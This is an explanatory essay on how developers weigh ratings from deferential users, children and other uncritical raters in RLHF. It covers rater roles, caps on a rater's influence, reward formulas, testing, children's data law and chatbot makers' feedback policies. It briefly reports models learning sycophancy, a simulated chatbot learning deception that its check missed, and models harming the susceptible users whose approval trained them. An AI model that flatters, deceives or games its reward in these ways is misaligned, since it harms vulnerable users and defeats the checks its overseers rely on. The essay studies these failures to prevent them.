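When no test can show whether raters judge well, as with advice about a quarrel, a developer must decide what to do with their ratings based on what the developer wants to learn from them. The ten-year-old's thumbs-up may be evidence that a child could follow the paragraph about nitrate, but not that its chemistry is correct.

### What a rating is taken to be

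*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. In extension, raters apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers used raters this way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

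Raters can supply evidence about something the designers don't know. If it is a fact about the world, such as the correct dose of a medicine, the raters need relevant knowledge. If it is a fact about people, such as what a community finds offensive, the raters should be a representative sample of that community or members who are good at telling what it thinks.

Raters with authority settle a question because of who they are, whether or not they find the best answer. Coyne compares them to a small legislature and recommends this role for political controversies. A lone rater lacks this authority, which requires a random or representative group and designers who have agreed to follow its decisions.

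Deferential users seem well suited to extension because they already try to work out what the company wants. But many would guess that it wants praise, when it needs to hear about mistakes. A written rule could correct that guess. For example, if the company asks people to mark every answer that lacks a warning, those eager to please will do so. The child and the farmer could also apply such a rule if it were simple enough.

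All three know better than any expert whether the answer was clear and usable to them, but their approval of a drug dose is not evidence that the dose is right. They also have limited authority over their own experience. If the farmer couldn't use an answer, a linguist who finds it clear can't overrule the farmer. This gives the farmer a say in how the chatbot talks to the farmer, but changing how it talks to all new readers would require feedback from a representative group of them.

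Coyne warns that raters given vague instructions will answer different questions, and a thumbs-up button is an extreme case because it usually comes without a question. The paper mainly recommends rating each quality separately, with its own raters, wording and way of counting votes. It leaves open whether sycophancy comes partly from confusing the three roles, but that seems likely wherever a developer treats users' reports that they liked an answer as evidence that it is true.

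### Complaints and approvals

Even for a single question, a rater's yes and no can differ greatly in value. As evidence, an approval is worth

P(approve | right answer) / P(approve | wrong answer)

which is the number by which it multiplies the odds that the answer is right. A thumbs-down multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by the corresponding ratio. For the raters in the opening section's table, judging polished answers, the values are:

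| Rater | Value of an approval | Value of a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Acquiescent | 1.4 | 40 |
| Unable to judge | 1 | 1 |

The acquiescent rater approves of nearly everything, so an objection is much more informative than an approval. But the figure of 40 falls to about 10 if 2% of taps land on the wrong button, because most of this rater's few objections to right answers are then slips. The figure also assumes that the rater knows something about the subject, since a complaint from someone who can't judge at all is no evidence of an error.

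### Five uses, from least to most influence

The safest use of this feedback is to find faulty answers. Suppose acquiescent raters who know a little about wells judge 1,000 polished answers, 50 of them wrong, and 2% of their taps are slips. They will give about 39 thumbs-downs, 14 of them to wrong answers. An expert who checks those 39 answers will find 14 errors, compared with about two in 39 answers picked at random. The other 36 errors draw no complaint, so a lack of complaints doesn't prove that the answers are safe. An expert should review the complaints before they are used in training, because a model penalized for every complaint will learn to avoid unwelcome truths.

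Ratings can also guide product design without changing the model. A developer might show some farmers the nitrate warning as text and others a picture with a spoken explanation, then ask each group whether they could follow it and what they would now do with the water. Designers choose which format to use, so they can ignore a result that looks like politeness and can reverse their choice later.

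A third use is to adapt the chatbot's style to the person who gave the rating. If the child keeps rejecting long replies, the chatbot can write shorter ones for that child. This carries a risk even though it affects nobody else, because a chatbot that follows one person's approval is best placed to flatter that person. The developer should therefore offer a fixed set of style options, such as sentence length, reading level, examples and tone, and check that each version makes the same claims. If the short answer leaves out the warning about babies, the child should get the longer one.

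Using this feedback as a limited part of the shared reward, the score that shapes the model for everyone, is riskier. Suppose experts write two correct and complete answers to each of 2,000 questions, and a panel of children picks the clearer one in each pair. The children can't pick a false answer, but the reward model may still learn from their choices to favour answers without qualifications, and then give high scores to false answers that have none. So even these ratings need a limit on their weight.

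Developers should not use this feedback to decide whether a response is true or safe. If ten thousand people who know nothing about medicine approve of a dose, their approvals don't change the odds that it is correct. Approvals from a pharmacist who rates generously would be some evidence, because the pharmacist has relevant knowledge. Developers should look for that knowledge, whatever the rater's age or schooling.

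### Limiting what ratings can change

The simplest limit is a cap on the total weight of each user's ratings. If a user has given n ratings and n is more than ten, a developer can weight each one by 10/n, so that 500 ratings from one user count as ten.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) supplies mathematics that helps to show what a cap does. It defines a measure of impact that, for a whole group of labellers, is the weighted average of the impacts they would have alone. Take pairs in which one answer is flattering and the other isn't. The impact of flattery is then proportional to the flattering answer's share of the vote minus one half. In the earlier example, ordinary raters chose that answer 30% of the time, for an impact of −0.2, and deferential raters 90% of the time, for +0.4. If deferential raters have 40% of the weight, the result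 is

0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.04

and flattery wins. If a cap holds them to 20%, the result is −0.08 and it loses.

To apply that cap, the developer has to know which raters are deferential. The developer can't identify them by age or schooling, just as personal traits barely predicted which raters were inconsistent. In practice, the developer can either test raters on items with known answers or cap a whole source, such as all the thumbs-ups from one app.

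A rater's influence also depends on how consistently they choose one side. According to another 2026 analysis that the same paper cites, labellers can steer the trained model by changing this consistency. Deferential raters gain extra influence unintentionally, because they pick the flattering answer nine times in ten. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that this advantage disappears in the limit where everyone always picks their preferred side.

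A developer could imitate that limit by giving each person one vote. Suppose everyone judges nine pairs and the developer records only whether each person chose the flattering answer in most of them. With 40% deferential raters, the flattering answer gets about 46% of these votes instead of 54%. But the rule also removes the extra influence of experts, who may be consistent because they know the answer.

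*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals with people who misreport their preferences to steer the model. Some earlier methods pay labellers in ways that reward honesty, but this is often impractical, so the paper proposes a way of combining ratings that needs no payments. Such methods address lying better than deference, because a user who believes the flattering answer is better is already reporting honestly.

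Another limit is to make the user's rating too small to outweigh a failed check. Let

reward = −F + 0.2u

where F is 1 if the answer fails a factual or safety check and 0 if it passes, and u is the predicted user rating, from 0 to 1. The best-liked false answer scores −0.8 and the least-liked correct one scores 0, so popularity can't reverse their order.

This protection weakens when the check makes mistakes. If one answer has a 15% higher chance of failing but raises u from 0 to 1, its average reward is still 0.05 higher. Training could then favour popular answers with faults that the check often misses, much as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned a form of deception that the veto didn't block. Liu and colleagues describe a penalty for drifting from the original model, which limits how far all the ratings together move the model but doesn't separate good ratings from bad.

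Tests before release need enough conversations from each kind of user. If 3,000 random conversations include 60 with children and none of the 60 is harmful, the true rate of harmful conversations with children could still be as high as about 5%, because zero cases in n trials leaves an upper limit near 3/n. Testing 3,000 conversations with children and finding none harmful would lower that limit to 0.1%. The developer can't pick out deferential users by age, so testers can write conversations in which the user plainly hopes for a particular answer.

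A developer can also wait to use a rating until the result of the advice is known. It could hold the homework chatbot's thumbs-ups until a test a week later, and the farmer's until a laboratory reports on the water. This is slow and leaves out everyone who never reports back. It suits advice with a clear outcome better than conversation.

### No single safe percentage

None of these studies gives a percentage of uncritical feedback that is safe for a shared model. The tolerable amount depends on the fault:

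- Acquiescence cancels out when the same person compares two answers, so even a large share does little harm there.
- Random guessing mainly costs data, since more comparisons can make up for it.
- Deference can reverse the result, which in the earlier example happened once it affected more than a third of raters.
- Where the chatbot can tell users apart, a small minority may be enough to teach it to harm that minority, as the 2% of susceptible users did in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

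The percentage of training data that comes from unreliable raters is a poor guide to how much harm their ratings could do. If 5% of ratings come from people guessing about recipes, that is a nuisance, but a much smaller share that rewards a model for encouraging users to gamble could be dangerous. The ratings' influence also depends on their weight in the reward and how strongly the model is optimized for that reward. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can weaken other safeguards, but it doesn't give an amount that would have been safe.

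### Should these raters be left out?

A developer who tries to remove bad raters by excluding people by age or schooling will lose many good raters and keep many bad ones, because these group labels explain so little of the difference in rating quality. On one American panel, the people who claimed postgraduate degrees acquiesced most. Excluding people for disagreeing with the majority is no better when they disagree because their lives are different. Coyne describes how designers can wipe out minority preferences by removing outliers or treating their votes as noise.

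Excluding these users' ratings also changes whom the model serves. If only educated adults rate the answers, training does not specifically reward a sentence that a ten-year-old can follow or an example that makes sense on a small farm. The model will get high ratings, but the people with the fewest other sources of help would get the answers that suit them least and would have no way to change that.

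Some faults are visible only to the people affected. A farmer can report that the advice assumes a pump that works all day, or that the translation used a word with another meaning in the next valley. A child can report that they took "concentration" to mean paying attention. An expert would have to guess these problems one by one. Coyne draws on standpoint theory, a school of philosophy, to argue similarly that often only people in a given situation can foresee how a decision will hurt them. Training on feedback from some users and ignoring others also raises a question of fairness, because the company is deciding whose experience counts.

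The first reason to keep these raters' approval out of the reward is to protect the raters themselves. A model that learns from a child's approval learns how to please children, whether or not it helps them. In the simulation, the model did the most harm to the users whose ratings had trained it to harm them, and leaving out their approval would have protected them.

Counting a deferential vote also gives the voter little influence. If the farmer approves because the company seems proud of the answer, the vote mostly reflects the company's opinion. The company can then cite the farmer's support for a choice it made itself. Coyne warns that designers can shift responsibility this way, claiming to follow independent raters while keeping control.

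Most arguments for including this feedback concern complaints and reports of confusion, while most arguments for excluding it concern approval, so a developer can act on both. It can collect feedback from everyone, send complaints to people who can check them, use choices between verified answers to learn which are clearer, and avoid using approval to decide what is true or safe.

This doesn't settle questions of value, such as how frankly a chatbot should talk to a ten-year-old about a parent's illness. Children have a stake in the answer and may know better than adults what frightens them. But a child can hardly judge what will turn out, ten years later, to have been good to hear, and parents disagree. A representative group could legitimately decide, but someone would still have to determine whether to include children and how much their votes count.

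### Weights, panels and stand-ins

If children are 10% of users but give 2% of ratings, a developer can make them count for 10% by giving each of their ratings a weight of 5 and each adult's a weight of 0.92. This is easy, but it amplifies the children's tendency to say yes along with their opinions, and it adds no information. Among 1,000 ratings, the children's share would still come from only 20 ratings. The whole set would be about as precise as 754 equally weighted ratings, from the formula (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

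A dedicated panel costs more but gives better data. The developer can choose members at random from the group, obtain parents' permission, read answers aloud, show each pair in both orders and include test items. A panel of 300 lets the developer estimate the share who prefer one version to within about 6 percentage points. A representative panel also comes closer to having authority than the self-selected users who press a button. But taking part changes members, who get better at rating with practice and may want to please the staff who run the sessions.

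Parents and teachers can stand in for children on questions that children can't answer. A teacher may see that a full solution leaves a pupil with nothing to learn, and a parent may know that a cheerful reply about dieting is dangerous for their child. Adults are worse at reporting a child's experience, and some will describe the child they would like to have. They make rating errors too. Greek teachers, for example, stayed close to an existing mark even when a checklist showed it was wrong.

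These options suit different questions. A developer could ask a panel of children whether a chemistry answer is clear, teachers whether it helps children learn, and a chemist whether it is true. Having someone else rate answers for adults who are new to reading is harder to justify. These adults have a right to speak for themselves, and farmers who read slowly, for example, usually need an answer read aloud more than they need a representative.

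### What the law allows

In the United States, the main law on young children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It covers children under 13 on services that are directed to children or whose operators actually know that a user is a child. Operators must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting, using or disclosing a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer regulator, amended its rules under the act in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

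Operators now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its commentary on the rule, the FTC stated that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. Suppose a toy company's talking bear sends a child's question to an AI company, which supplies the reply. This disclosure is integral because the bear can't answer without it. If the AI company also wants to train on the conversation, the toy company needs the parent's separate consent, and it must still let the child play if the parent says no.

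The statement concerns disclosure to third parties. When a company trains its own chatbot on a child's ratings, the ordinary requirements of notice and parental consent apply instead. The amended rule also prohibits operators from keeping a child's data indefinitely (Data Protection Report, *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement*, 2025). Parents can require operators to delete the data, according to the FTC's summary, but deleting a rating from a log doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

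A voice assistant may record a child's spoken request without parental consent if it collects nothing else, uses the recording only to respond and deletes it immediately. That exception does not cover saving the recording as training data.

COPPA controls whose information a company may use and with whose permission, but it puts few limits on what a model learns from that information. The FTC considered restricting techniques that keep children online, and one commenter asked it to cover AI chatbots, but it didn't adopt the restriction. With a parent's consent, a company could still train a chatbot by rewarding it for a child's approval. COPPA also doesn't protect a ten-year-old using a parent's account if the service is for a general audience and the company doesn't know a child is typing.

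Consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it for children under 16, though member states may set that age as low as 13. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 set it at 13. A company can also rely on its "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh them. The GDPR requires particular care in weighing these when the person is a child. Google lists legitimate interests as a ground for improving its models in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

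In Britain, the data regulator's Children's Code also covers online services that children are likely to use. It asks them to put the child's best interests first and set privacy high by default. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds a duty to consider children's need for protection when designing such services. None of these laws has a specific rule on training AI with children's ratings, so much depends on how a regulator weighs the competing interests. The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the AI that results from such training, because it bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age and distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

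### What the companies do

The three largest American chatbot makers treat a rating as permission to use more than the rating. OpenAI's opt-out from training doesn't cover rated conversations, and Google's has a similar gap. When someone sends feedback on Gemini with the setting that saves their activity turned off, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of that person's chats and may use them to improve its models. Trained staff review the feedback, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years. Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five years and may train on them, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

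For teenagers with linked accounts, the sample screen in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) shows training switched on, so a parent has to turn it off. OpenAI's help page on training lists no exception to the feedback rule for teenagers whose parents have turned training off. By contrast, in March 2025 Google saved adults' Gemini activity automatically but required users under 18 to turn saving on (Google, 2025). For school accounts, Google promises not to train its general language models on content without permission.

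Parents can't tell from Google's notices whether a child's feedback on Gemini could train a model. Children under 13 can use Gemini if a parent allows it, though not through supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Google doesn't offer these children the setting that saves activity, and it has said it won't train its models on what they do, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's Gemini AI will soon be accessible to kids under 13*. But it invites them to mark bad responses, and it can train on other users' feedback even when it doesn't train on their other activity. Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13* lists improving services among the uses of a child's information and doesn't mention AI training.

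Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. Its *Minimum age requirement access restriction* describes how the company uses age information from app stores in some US states to enforce this rule. If the restriction works, it keeps both children's approval and their complaints out of the data. A child who borrows a parent's account gets past it, and the child's ratings are then counted as an adult's.

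Anthropic also removes the user's ID from feedback before using it and doesn't combine the feedback with that person's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it hinders safeguards that require knowing which ratings came from the same person, such as capping one user's influence, estimating how generously they rate, or waiting for a delayed result. Replacing the ID with a random code would be enough to link a person's ratings, but the more conversations share a code, the easier it becomes to work out whose they are.
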